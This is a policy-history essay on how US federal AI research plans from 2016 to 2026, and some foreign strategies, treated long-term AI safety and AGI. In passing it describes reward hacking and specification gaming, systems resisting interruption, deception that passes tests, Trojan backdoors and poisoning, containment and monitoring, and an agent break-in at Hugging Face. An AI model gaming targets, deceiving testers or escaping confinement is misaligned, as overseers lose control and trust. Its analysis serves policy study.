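Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to acquire the "security mindset" of computer security experts, who spend much of their time trying to break into the systems they defend. Machine-learning researchers had made fast progress by building things to see what happened. Critch thought this was reasonable for the systems of 2016 but dangerous for superintelligent machines, which might find clever ways around their constraints. He wanted a theory that could predict how such a machine would behave before anyone ran it, "even in testing phases".

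Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public money so that researchers could work on alignment early instead of reacting to serious problems later. Nick Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute, named four topics that he called "shovel ready":

- scalable oversight, or keeping a learning system on course when feedback from people becomes rare;
- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist when people step in to stop it;
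- reward hacking, or preventing a system from earning its reward by a destructive shortcut, such as causing problems in order to solve them;
- value learning.

The Future of Life Institute argued for public funding on the grounds that profits from AI paid for more AI research, but companies had little financial reason to fund work on safety and ethics outside their own products. The Council made a similar case for funding research that industry neglects.

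AAAI also wanted the government to fund safety, but as a branch of engineering. It saw no difference between losing control of an AI system and losing control of any other autonomous system. It worried about speed and scale, because software can make more decisions, and make them faster, than people can monitor. High-speed trading had already produced an "arms race" of this kind, and AAAI suggested that the government consider limits in some settings. This was one of the few restrictions proposed in MIRI's selection, although AAAI described superintelligence as a false perception of threat. The AI group of another scientific society, the ACM, put superintelligence decades away, if it ever came, and pointed out that exaggerated belief in AI could cause harm by encouraging people to use systems carelessly.

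The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of "rogue AI", arguing that they assume machines can become sentient. This was a poor argument, and the submission from Nate Soares of MIRI contained an answer to it. He wrote that the researchers who worried about AI expected machines to pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite the intended ones, rather than to wake up and rebel.

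Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made a better case. He wrote that nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI or even shown that it was possible, so officials should not use alarming language that implied a known danger. It is hard for an agency to weigh such a risk against road deaths, for which it has figures. But the lack of a figure does not make the risk small, and Hagemann's advice was about how officials should talk, not whether they should fund research.

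Not everyone in industry was relaxed. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and he was even more worried that rich and powerful people might one day run many copies of their own brains in software.

The Council found that respondents, including some of the most worried, generally opposed broad rules for AI research or practice. Soares recommended against "broad regulatory interventions" because experts were very uncertain about the future and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime. He preferred research and incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing one another.

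### Did a submission shape the plan's paragraph?

It is unknown who on the interagency task force wrote the plan's paragraph on long-term safety, or whether a public comment influenced it. The plan lists the request for public comments among its sources, and the comments arrived more than two months before it was published. Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology co-chaired the subcommittee that prepared the report and also sat on the task force.

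The wording gives little evidence of direct influence. Only one of Bostrom's four topics, value learning, appears in the paragraph. Confinement and self-monitoring make up half of the paragraph's list, but none of the comments that MIRI reprinted mention either. The papers cited in the plan's footnote on safety discuss both.

Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA and co-chair of the task force, already knew of these ideas before the consultation. He had been a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2009 and 2010. The institute also recorded a visit from him and had been advising IARPA on existential risk "for some time". These ties make it easier to understand how such a paragraph got into a federal research plan, but they are not evidence that Matheny wrote it.

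### What the Council concluded

The Council described the worst case more frankly in the report than in the plan. It wrote that if superintelligent machines escaped human understanding and control, people might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It noted that this scenario was familiar from science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had drawn attention to it. It contrasted the scenario with the view, "held by many researchers", that intelligent systems would work as helpers and teammates of people.

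The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In their covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, said it was "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years.

The Council argued that the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of harmful superintelligence were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems while investing in research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". It thought harmful superintelligence deserved some attention but should not be "the main driver" of AI policy.

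The report makes four recommendations to put this into practice. The subcommittee on AI should monitor progress and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones. The government should monitor AI in other countries. Companies should keep the government informed of their progress, including the likelihood of reaching a milestone soon. Federal agencies should prioritize basic and long-term research. None of these recommendations includes a budget, a deadline, or instructions for officials once a milestone has passed.

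When OSTP asked researchers which milestones to look for, they gave three kinds of answer. Some proposed success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot doing all routine housework as well as a person. Others proposed a single method that could replace several separate ones. A third group proposed solutions to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The Council's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Large language models passed this milestone years ago. The housework robot is a less useful warning sign because it also requires physical dexterity, which a system would not need to outperform people at most intellectual work.

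President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with Wired, parts of which MIRI quoted. He said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would indicate general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades away, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and work out what to do.

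### When the same-policies argument works

The argument is valid. If one course of action is best whether or not a fear is justified, the government can adopt it without deciding how likely the fear is to come true. For example, a city that floods in ordinary rain should clear its drains whether or not a once-in-a-century flood is on the way.

Suppose that the city could also build a $10 million flood barrier, which would prevent $1 billion of damage in the great flood but do nothing in ordinary rain. The two cases now call for different policies, so the city has to estimate a probability after all. The barrier is worth building only if the chance of the flood is above 1 per cent. In AI policy, better testing of driverless cars resembles the drains. Research on whether a system would keep its goals after rewriting its own software is closer to the barrier, because it wouldn't help with a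 photo-captioning program.

The Council partly allowed for this by including long-term research in its list of policies, in effect recommending that somebody start designing the barrier. But a government cannot use the argument to decide how much to spend on the design, because that depends on how likely the danger is, and the argument was supposed to avoid that question.

The argument can also fail on timing. If the barrier takes 15 years to build, the city can safely wait for a forecast that comes 20 years ahead of the flood, but not for one that comes only five years ahead. Obama's remark about future generations depends on the warning coming early enough to finish the work. The Council had reasons to doubt that it would. Researchers had told it that major advances in computer science have historically taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. In a footnote,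 it gave 2030 as the early end of expert opinion on when AGI might arrive. To be ready by then, work that takes 15 years should have started in 2015, the year before the report. The Council also acknowledged that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor, which would shorten the warning further.

Dealing with today's problems prepares people for later ones only if the later ones have small early versions, as many do. A robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to has the same fault as a far more powerful system with a badly specified goal, and researchers can study the robot safely. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also supports the Council's position, because it was an early failure of confinement that people survived and could learn from. But Critch worried about failures that do not appear until a system is capable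 enough to cause them. A program too weak to mislead its testers will pass a test for deception, but that result is little evidence about a stronger successor. Moore's list of tests would not help either if an outcome were so severe that nobody could learn from its first occurrence.

The two sets of policies differ most over the speed of AI research in general. The National Science and Technology Council recommended a steady increase in it, and quoted Jason Furman, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, as saying that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". Faster progress is mostly good news if the fears are unjustified, but if they are justified, it leaves less time to solve the safety problems, unless safety research speeds up at least as much.

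The Council's best defence is that the people who took the fears most seriously asked for much the same things. Soares opposed broad regulation. The Future of Life Institute wanted to develop the wisdom to manage technology faster, rather than slow the technology down. Nobody in MIRI's selection called for a halt. There was also very little to regulate in 2016, when no company had anything close to general AI and nobody had an accepted test for alignment, so rules written then would probably have fitted the wrong kind of system. These are convincing reasons not to regulate early, but they do less to excuse the missing budget, because Goodfellow, AAAI and the Future of Life Institute had all asked for research money and the Council named no sum.

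MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable, and hoped that they would lead to a deeper discussion among researchers. Serious discussion in a White House document was an achievement for a small organisation whose subject many scientists regarded as science fiction, even though the document advised against doing much about it. Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* described the two documents as a comprehensive view of the problems. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) was more critical. It said that the White House had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators and that "more research is needed" was a key phrase. It described the decision not to press for broad regulation as the most important news for researchers.

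### The forecasts ten years later

The Council's confidence about timing does not fit well with the evidence it cited. It referred to a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which 80 per cent of the AI researchers who responded believed that human-level general AI would eventually arrive, and half gave it at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. The covering letter called its arrival before October 2036 "very unlikely". If "very unlikely" means a 10 per cent chance, anyone who accepted both statements would have to put the chance of arrival at 10 per cent for the 20 years to October 2036 and at least 40 per cent for the next four years or so.

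The Council warned that the survey's predictions were highly uncertain. It cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and another, by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Most of these put general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made. Officials therefore had a good reason to discount new predictions that general AI was near. But if forecasts beyond ten years are so unreliable, calling general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years was also too confident.

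By late 2026 two founders of Google DeepMind expected AGI much sooner than the Council had. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reported that Legg called the 65% figure provisional but put the chance at more than half.

| Forecast | What it refers to | Expected date |
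|---|---|---|
| Covering letter, October 2016 | Broad intelligence equal to or above that of people | "Very unlikely" before October 2036 |
| Range of expert opinion in the 2016 report | AGI | From 2030 to centuries away |
| Survey cited in the 2016 report | Human-level general AI | At least a 50 per cent chance by 2040, according to half of respondents |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Between late 2028 and late 2029 |
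| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

Hassabis's definition is close to the Council's definition of general AI. If anything, his standard is higher, since he has proposed testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Legg's "minimal" version suggests a lower standard. Both men helped to found the same company, so their opinions are not independent, and they have a commercial interest in the subject. Their forecasts could also prove as premature as most of the 95 in the review. Even so, both expect AGI before the earliest date the Council gave for expert opinion in 2016.

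If Hassabis is right, general AI will arrive 12 or 13 years after the report. Safety research that needed 15 years to mature would have had to begin in 2013 or 2014 to be ready by then, and a programme that started when the report came out would finish in 2031. The 15-year figure comes from a period when people did all the research. AI now does a growing share of the work and may shorten that time, though the Council could not have counted on this in 2016.

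## What later US research plans did with the paragraph, from 2019 to the present

The National Science and Technology Council has revised the research plan twice. In June 2019 it reprinted the paragraph on long-term safety word for word. In May 2023 it dropped the paragraph, along with its four lines of research, and instead warned of existential risk from AGI. In July 2025 the White House promised a third revision, but it had apparently not published one by late August 2026.

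### The 2019 update

The reprint is weak evidence of what officials thought of the paragraph, because the Council reprinted most of the plan. It kept the body of each 2016 chapter and added a new passage, labelled "2019 Update", at the top. The paragraph on long-term safety was kept along with the text around it, as was the footnote citing four papers. Michael Kratsios, then President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, wrote in the covering letter that several respondents to a public consultation had reaffirmed the seven original strategies and that nobody had called for removing one.

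The new passage in Strategy 4, the chapter on safety and security, better shows what worried officials in 2019. The National Science and Technology Council wrote there that attackers can make an AI system act wrongly, learn something false or reveal private information, and it named an attack of each kind. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a system misreads it, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a system learns from. In model inversion, the attacker queries a trained system until it reveals private information from its training data. The Council admitted that technical solutions to these problems "remain elusive".

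Defending a system against attackers is a different task from giving it the right goal. In the notation of Russell and colleagues, someone who puts stickers on a stop sign falsifies φ, the assumptions about the environment, because the designers assumed clean signs. The robot vacuum cleaner has the wrong ψ, or requirements, and would dump its dirt even without an attacker. In 2019 the Council wanted evidence that a system "does exactly what it is supposed to do and no more". Applying that standard requires a correct specification of what the system is supposed to do.

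One part of the new passage does address the longer term. The Council called for methods to make the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment" of AI safe, and said that these methods must "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI". In 2016 it had asked for confinement only during evaluation. The 2019 wording has no such limit, and it requires containment to improve as systems do. A locked-down computer adequate for a chess program may not contain a system that can find flaws in the computer's software.

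The Council also divided the job of defining safety. Designers' goals would define safe objectives, users' habits would define safe operation, and evaluators' understanding would define the measures of safety. This partly reconciles the 2016 plan's separate alignment targets, but it has two weaknesses. Habits are a poor guide to what is safe, since many drivers habitually look at their phones. And a measure that depends on evaluators' understanding will fail once a system does things they cannot understand, which is when the Council most needed its methods to scale. The public has no say in the definitions and appears in the passage only as one of the groups that will judge how safe AI has become.

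### "Value alignment" as a problem of teamwork

The 2019 update also contains a new sentence about value alignment in Strategy 2, the chapter on collaboration between people and AI. It states that designing "human-AI ethics and value alignment" into systems "remains an open research area". The surrounding sentences cover explainability, fairness and transparency, which help people work with a machine, and companies' own principles for such collaboration. The Council evidently used "alignment" in its looser, ethical sense. It did not connect the sentence with the paragraph on value alignment eleven pages later.

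Strategy 2 already had a passage closer to the technical sense, which the Council had written in 2016 and kept. According to it, people and AI systems "must share common goals and have a mutual understanding of them". If a rescue team wants to find survivors in a collapsed building, but its robot has the goal of mapping as much rubble as possible, the robot will spend its battery on the large, empty car park. The mismatch in goals causes this problem without anyone attacking the robot or the robot treating anyone unfairly.

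The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022), a think tank's comment on the next revision of the plan, quotes the new sentence but wrongly credits it to the 2016 edition. That edition, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, has no such sentence in its chapters on collaboration, ethics or safety. The mistake is easy to make because the sentence's paragraph in the 2019 update begins by quoting a principle from 2016. Readers who rely on the comment will think that officials treated value alignment as a matter of teamwork from the start, but in 2016 they put the term under safety.

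The institute agreed that the research area was important and asked, "to whom specifically are AI systems aligned?" It argued that a system that supports one individual needs a fundamentally different design from one that supports society as a whole. It gave two examples. Employers use software that schedules shifts from last-minute data, which raises productivity but leaves low-paid workers with unpredictable hours. Social media companies use recommendation software that keeps people engaged by promoting extremist content. In both cases the software may be doing what its owner wants, so aligning it more closely with the owner's goals would not help the people it harms.

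### What respondents said about long-term safety

AAAI did not discuss the paragraph on long-term safety in its comment to the 2018 consultation, one of NITRD's *AI RFI Responses* (2018). It repeated several arguments it had made in 2016, including its doubts about superintelligence, and still described Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as recent.

AAAI nevertheless had a more immediate reason to want work on self-monitoring, one of the paragraph's four topics. Many systems keep learning after release, so testing them beforehand cannot establish how they will behave a year later. AAAI thought self-monitoring might be essential for such systems. It also proposed using AI to detect dangerous behaviour in other AI systems and "safely shut them down", a step the Council had left out in 2016. It was less hopeful about formal verification, or mathematical proof, which it said might be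 useful but was "limiting" for software that adapts, plans and learns. That is a problem for the paragraph's request for values that are "provably" resistant to change, because a system that rewrites itself is an extreme case of software that adapts.

The wording of this comment very probably reached the plan, unlike that of the 2016 comments that MIRI reprinted. AAAI recommended studying "existing practices in safety engineering in other engineering fields". The Council wrote in 2019 that engineers might borrow "existing practices in safety engineering in other fields", and both texts go on to mention "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". The Council may have taken the phrase from AAAI's earlier comment, which made the same argument, but coincidence is unlikely. The Council softened the point, writing about the "potential misbehavior" of AI systems where AAAI had written about "loss of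 control" of them. It left out AAAI's suggestion that the government consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions, because it had restricted the update to research and excluded regulation.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did not mention the long-term paragraph in 2022, though it might have been expected to defend it. Its advice on Strategy 4 was that safety research must keep pace with the technology. Accidents could become more frequent as AI systems spread into more sectors, and more severe as they spread into higher-stakes uses. The institute saw a particular danger of catastrophe in crucial sectors such as agriculture, and in general-purpose systems used across many sectors. It expected some safety methods to carry over to more advanced systems, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and others to need redesigning, citing Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*.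 It asked only for an open-minded debate between people who emphasise near-term problems and those who emphasise long-term ones.

The Council's summaries of the two consultations do not mention long-term safety. Nearly 50 people and organisations responded in 2018, and the Council highlighted their interest in practical applications and their calls for trustworthy AI, by which it meant fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. More than 60 responded in 2022, and a majority of them referred to the chapter on ethics or the chapter on safety. The Council concluded that academia, industry and the public were giving higher priority to safe, transparent and equitable AI that respects privacy. These summaries do not explain why the next edition mentions existential risk. That edition also discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a year after the institute sent its comment,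 so officials were probably still revising the text in the weeks before publication.

### The 2023 update

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) rewrote the chapters instead of adding to them. The writing team had 27 members from across the government. Ten came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency for measurement and technical standards, which fits the edition's strong emphasis on testing. The update replaced all five of the old subsections in Strategy 4 with two new ones, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI", so the Council did not single out the subsection on long-term safety for removal.

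"Building Safe AI" ends with three sentences on the long term. The Council wrote that long-term risks include "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", and that AGI might come "through self-modifying AI or other means". The 2016 paragraph had named no harm. The words "or other means" also broaden the scope, because in 2016 the Council had considered only systems that rewrite their own software. The 2016 wording would not have covered a dangerous system created by training a new model, which is how companies have mostly made language models more capable.

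The Council's 2023 edition mentioned existential risk but no longer described what researchers should do. It said only that the risks "are difficult to quantify currently and need additional research". A grant officer could have cited the earlier editions to support a project on value learning. An officer citing the 2023 edition to support work on existential risk would have to decide what such work consists of, and the passage cites no papers that would help. Ryan Hagemann had objected in 2016 that nobody had quantified the risk, and concluded that officials should avoid alarming language. The Council used such language anyway and treated the lack of numbers as a reason for research.

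The passage describes two further long-term risks. People may build AI so deeply into daily life that it causes large social or environmental problems nobody can now predict. Even quite modest software could do this if enough hospitals, ports and power companies depended on it.

The other is specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the task the target was meant to measure. Suppose a city has 400 potholes, each with one complaint, and scores a learning system on how many complaints it closes. The system can close 10 complaints a day by sending out repair crews, or 200 a day by marking complaints as duplicates. If it tries both methods and repeats whichever scores better, it will gradually stop sending crews. Two days of only marking duplicates would give it a perfect score without any potholes being repaired.

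Specification gaming is closely related to goal misspecification, which the Council listed in 2016 and 2019 as an ordinary reason why AI systems are hard to make safe. The 2023 edition omits that list. Misspecification is a fault in the instruction, while gaming is behaviour that exploits the fault. The city's scoring rule is faulty from the first day, but it does no harm if the software can only send crews. A system is more likely to find the loophole if it can take more actions and is better at searching through them, which gives the Council a reason to expect the problem to grow. Calling the problem long-term is still odd, because simple systems also game their specifications. One example is the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that switches off its camera to avoid seeing a mess.

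Traces of the four research lines from 2016 survive in other parts of the 2023 edition, mostly without the concern about powerful systems that had brought them together:

- On confinement, the Council had written in 2019 of the "containment" of AI. In the matching sentence of 2023 it wrote of "monitoring". A monitor can report that a system is doing something it should not, but it does not restrict what the system can reach. The Council did take up a matter that it had left open in 2016, and now described the amount of testing needed before deployment as a fundamental question.
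- Proof survives as formal verification, which the Council hoped could "characterize boundaries of behavior". Such a proof is about what a system does, and the 2016 item was about whether its values stay the same.
- Something like value learning appears in the chapter on collaboration, where the Council wanted machines to anticipate their human teammates' "capabilities and intentions". The purpose is now better teamwork.
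- Self-monitoring has no direct successor. The Council asked for people to monitor systems throughout their working life, and it warned in the chapter on collaboration that a "human in the loop" does not reliably catch errors.

The language of alignment is also spread over several chapters of the 2023 edition. In Strategy 3, on ethics, the Council used the word in its looser sense, calling for "values-aligned" design that considers several values together because equity, fairness, privacy and autonomy can conflict. In "Securing AI" it listed "appropriate metrics for goal alignment" among the open questions of AI security, next to protection against attacks. This is probably the technical sense, since such a metric would presumably measure how far a system's goals match the intended ones, but the Council did not define the phrase or say whose goals it meant. In the introduction it wrote of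 aligning AI with "American values", which makes a nation the alignment target. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had asked a year earlier to whom AI systems are aligned, and the 2023 edition contains more than one answer.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage on the long term | Two sentences under their own heading | The same two sentences | Three new sentences without a heading |
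| Harm named in it | None | None | Existential risk, large-scale social or environmental problems, specification gaming |
| Route to the danger | Software that rewrites itself | Software that rewrites itself | AGI, by self-modification "or other means" |
| Research requested | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, values that survive rewriting | The same, with a separate call for containment that scales | "Additional research" |
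| New uses of "alignment" | "Value-alignment" under safety | "Value alignment" under collaboration | "Values-aligned" design, "goal alignment" metrics |

The Council did not connect its warning with its research goals. In Strategy 1, on long-term investment, it asked for research "toward the vision of general-purpose AI" and described the new large language models as a step in that direction. It wanted researchers to reduce the models' fabrications and biases, protect privacy and design "appropriate safeguards". Twelve pages later, it named AGI as a source of existential risk. A government can reasonably pursue a technology while studying its dangers, but the Council did not say how agencies should weigh these aims against each other, or whether work on general-purpose systems should wait for any safety results.

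### Whether money followed

The plan allots no money, so the best sign that anyone acted on the 2016 paragraph would be a federal programme on one of its four topics. The Council's 2019 update lists the efforts that agencies had begun since 2016 to support Strategy 4. Three are research programmes that correspond closely to the three kinds of attack in the new text.

GARD, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced in February 2019, is about deception, such as the altered stop sign that makes a system do the wrong thing. The other two came in December 2018 from IARPA, whose director had co-chaired the 2016 task force. SAILS is about attacks that make a system reveal private data. TrojAI is about systems that have learned the wrong thing because somebody planted a hidden behaviour, or Trojan, during training.

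TrojAI comes closest to the concerns of the long-term paragraph. An attacker might, for example, add pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them to a training set and label them as speed-limit signs. The trained system would still read ordinary stop signs correctly, so it could score well on a test of 10,000 signs without revealing the Trojan if none of them had a yellow square. A system that had acquired a bad goal by accident, and behaved well until it had a chance to act on it, would be hard to test for the same reason. Methods for finding Trojans in trained models might therefore help to find such goals. However, the programme was a defence against people who plant Trojans deliberately, and a bad goal can arise without an attacker.

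The remaining entries on the Council's list are not research programmes. The Department of Transportation published guidance on automated vehicles in October 2018, and by May 2019 fourteen companies had released voluntary assessments of how they built safety into their design and testing. In its AI strategy, the Defense Department had committed to "leading in military ethics and AI safety" as one of five key actions.

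Alignment in the looser sense did better. The Council's list of new ethics programmes included DARPA's Explainable AI, which aimed to make systems easier to understand without losing accuracy, and a joint programme on fairness between the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon. Officials could justify this spending with present-day cases, such as medical software that could not explain a diagnosis, but they had no examples of a machine that had rewritten its own goals.

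Long-term safety is also absent from the summaries of the government's two progress reports. The main messages of NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* are the breadth of federal AI research, the advantage of having many agencies with different missions, and the breakthroughs that resulted. The summary of NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report* describes substantial investment in challenges such as climate change, health care, cybersecurity and defence. Both reports group federal research by the plan's strategies, so each has a part on safety, but these categories are too broad to separate work on an AI system's goals from work on problems such as stickers that make AI systems misread stop signs.

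In 2023, NSF offered about $20 million for research on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the nearest thing to a federal programme on the paragraph's subject. It invited work on examining the internals of trained models for behaviour that ordinary tests would miss, and on monitoring systems for unexpected behaviour after deployment. It excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better general performance. The programme overlaps with the paragraph's self-monitoring item, but it covered all systems that learn, whether or not they could rewrite themselves.

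NSF ran the programme with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which provided part of the money. Open Philanthropy had for years treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. The funders' involvement explains the programme at least as well as the 2016 paragraph does. As in the arrangement with Amazon on fairness, NSF shared the cost with an outside partner that had its own interest in the subject.

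Of the four items, self-monitoring got a successor, though it came late and was only partial. None of the programmes on the Council's 2019 list was about value learning, confinement, or values that persist when a system modifies itself. Individual grants may well have supported researchers on these topics, since agencies fund far more projects than a list of highlights can include. But a grant for inverse reinforcement learning would not by itself show that an agency was following the plan, because Russell and Ng had been publishing on the method since 2000.

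### The promised successor

In 2025 the government asked the public for comments on a new research plan. In its 2026 budget, NSF soon cited the request's mention of AI research infrastructure to support its own spending on data and computing. In July 2025 the Trump administration promised to publish the research plan, as one of many recommendations in its AI Action Plan. ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, provides the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

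The Action Plan gives some idea of what the new edition might contain. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the research plan was to prioritise theoretical, computational and experimental work that could lead to new kinds of AI. The administration said that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work, so it also called for breakthroughs in "interpretability, control, and robustness" and wanted the research plan to prioritise them. Interpretability means understanding what happens inside a model, and control means keeping a system within limits that people set.

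This agenda overlaps with the 2016 paragraph more than its wording suggests. Research on control would cover much of what the Council had called confinement, and interpretability could help a monitor check a system's goals as well as its behaviour. The paragraph's two items about values have no counterpart in the agenda. An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do has good reason to want interpretability and control, whatever he thinks about extinction. But a fully controllable system does what its controller wants, so the agenda leaves open the question that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had raised about everyone other than the controller.

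The new plan seems not to have come out. On 20 August 2026, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP, the White House science office, still had to produce an AI plan, most likely this one. The office's director by then was Michael Kratsios, who had signed the covering letter of the 2019 update. Unless OSTP has published the plan since, the 2023 edition, with its three sentences on existential risk, is still the latest.

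Each year OSTP and the White House budget office tell agencies which research to favour in their budget requests. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) did so in September 2025, and *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) gave the priorities for 2028 in July 2026. An agency has more reason to follow such a memorandum than a research plan, because one of the two signatories runs the office that reviews its budget. The 2028 priorities are an annex to a wider report on American science. The report aims to move support from "legacy institutions" to individual scientists, according to *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2026).

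In August 2026 OSTP also completed the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, which Congress requires after each National Security Strategy. Stan reported that it treats AI and autonomy, along with undersea and space technology, as a priority for battlefield dominance.

The Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), offers indirect evidence that the research plan is still missing. It mentions several of OSTP's publications but no new research plan. Of the 103 recommendations it counted, agencies had completed a public output for seven and carried out 54 in part as of 27 August 2026. Nine were in progress, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public information. The audit found that agencies had done best where they could satisfy a recommendation simply by issuing a document, and publishing a research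 plan would be that kind of task.

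## What other countries' strategies said about general AI and human control

By the end of 2022 governments had published 62 national AI strategies, and nobody appears to have counted how many discuss AGI. One text that resembles the US and UK passages fairly closely is from China, where a government committee called in 2019 for research on the risks of "more advanced" AI in the future. But Chinese officials wrote much more about keeping AI controllable, which is a different aim from giving it the right goals.

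### Counting the strategies

The figure of 62 comes from the 2023 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics, as reported in Digital Watch's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launches 2023 edition of AI Index*. The count begins with Canada's 2017 strategy, so it leaves out the US research plan of October 2016. Our World in Data's *AI Policy (AI Index, 2023)* defines a strategy as a document that communicates the aim of supporting the development of AI while maximising the benefits for society. A government that published only a warning about AI would therefore not be counted.

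Other studies count different sets of strategies. *Missing Persons*, a study of whether governments consulted their citizens about AI strategies, uses a data set of 68 countries and the European Union. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) lists more than 65 countries with a strategy, as well as the African Union, the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic region. It codes the strategies by elements of policy design, such as support for research and the analysis of "emerging AI challenges". That last category could cover a chapter on AGI or one on fake videos, so a strategy coded under it may not discuss AGI.

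No published content analysis seems to have coded the strategies of 2016 to 2022 for AGI, long-term safety or existential risk. In a similar study, *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined official AI documents from 11 countries and the EU and concluded that none addresses AGI. But most of these documents are too recent to show whether the earlier strategies did. For Britain they discuss an action plan from January 2025, and for the United States, White House guidance from April 2025, so their finding does not contradict the passages of 2016 and 2021.

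Koundouri and colleagues also counted ten keywords, including "risk", "safe" and "ethic" but not "AGI". They report that "risk" makes up 0.742 per cent of the words in the British text and 0.046 per cent in the Chinese one. This 16-fold difference is not reliable evidence that British officials worry more about risk, because the Chinese figures are probably for some document other than China's national plan of 2017. Every Chinese figure is close to a multiple of 0.046, which fits a text of about 2,200 words in which "risk" occurs once and "safe" three times. The national plan is several times longer.

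*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of Africa, comes closest to coding strategies for alignment. It covers the strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union that were public by mid-2026, together with 35 speeches and statements. It separates "proximate" safety, which covers present problems such as disinformation and biased software, from "structural" safety, which includes the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems with goals "misaligned with human welfare". All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. Ratings for safety ranged from low in six strategies to high in two (Nigeria and Morocco), but the safety material was overwhelmingly proximate. Morocco went furthest in stressing the risks of advanced AI.

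The structural category is so broad that a government could have engaged with it by writing about the power of foreign companies, without mentioning misaligned goals. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of either, so probably few of these strategies discuss alignment. However, most of the documents date from after 2022.

Software has not filled the gap. Yelizarova (2022), in *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing*, described a tool that the accountancy firm PwC built and the Future of Life Institute used to compare AI policies. The tool groups paragraphs by the words that tend to occur together, and people then check and name the groups. This works well for common themes, such as skills or data, but poorly for rare ones. If 60 strategies have 300 paragraphs each, and five of the strategies include a paragraph on AGI, the software has to pick out five paragraphs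 among 18,000, and it will most likely put them in a larger group, such as ethics. The tool also handled only documents in English.

A search for "AGI" would also miss the texts that matter most: the 2016 US paragraph, which does not mention general AI, and the 2019 Chinese sentence, which uses the words "more advanced". For now, the only reliable way to find such passages is to read the documents.

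### "Safe, reliable and controllable": China's plan of 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017 as *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan is mostly about growth. Its targets were for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation.

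A passage on uncertainty warns that AI may change employment, disrupt the law and social ethics, violate privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It concludes that the government must prevent and restrain risks in advance and ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", a phrase that later Chinese documents repeat.

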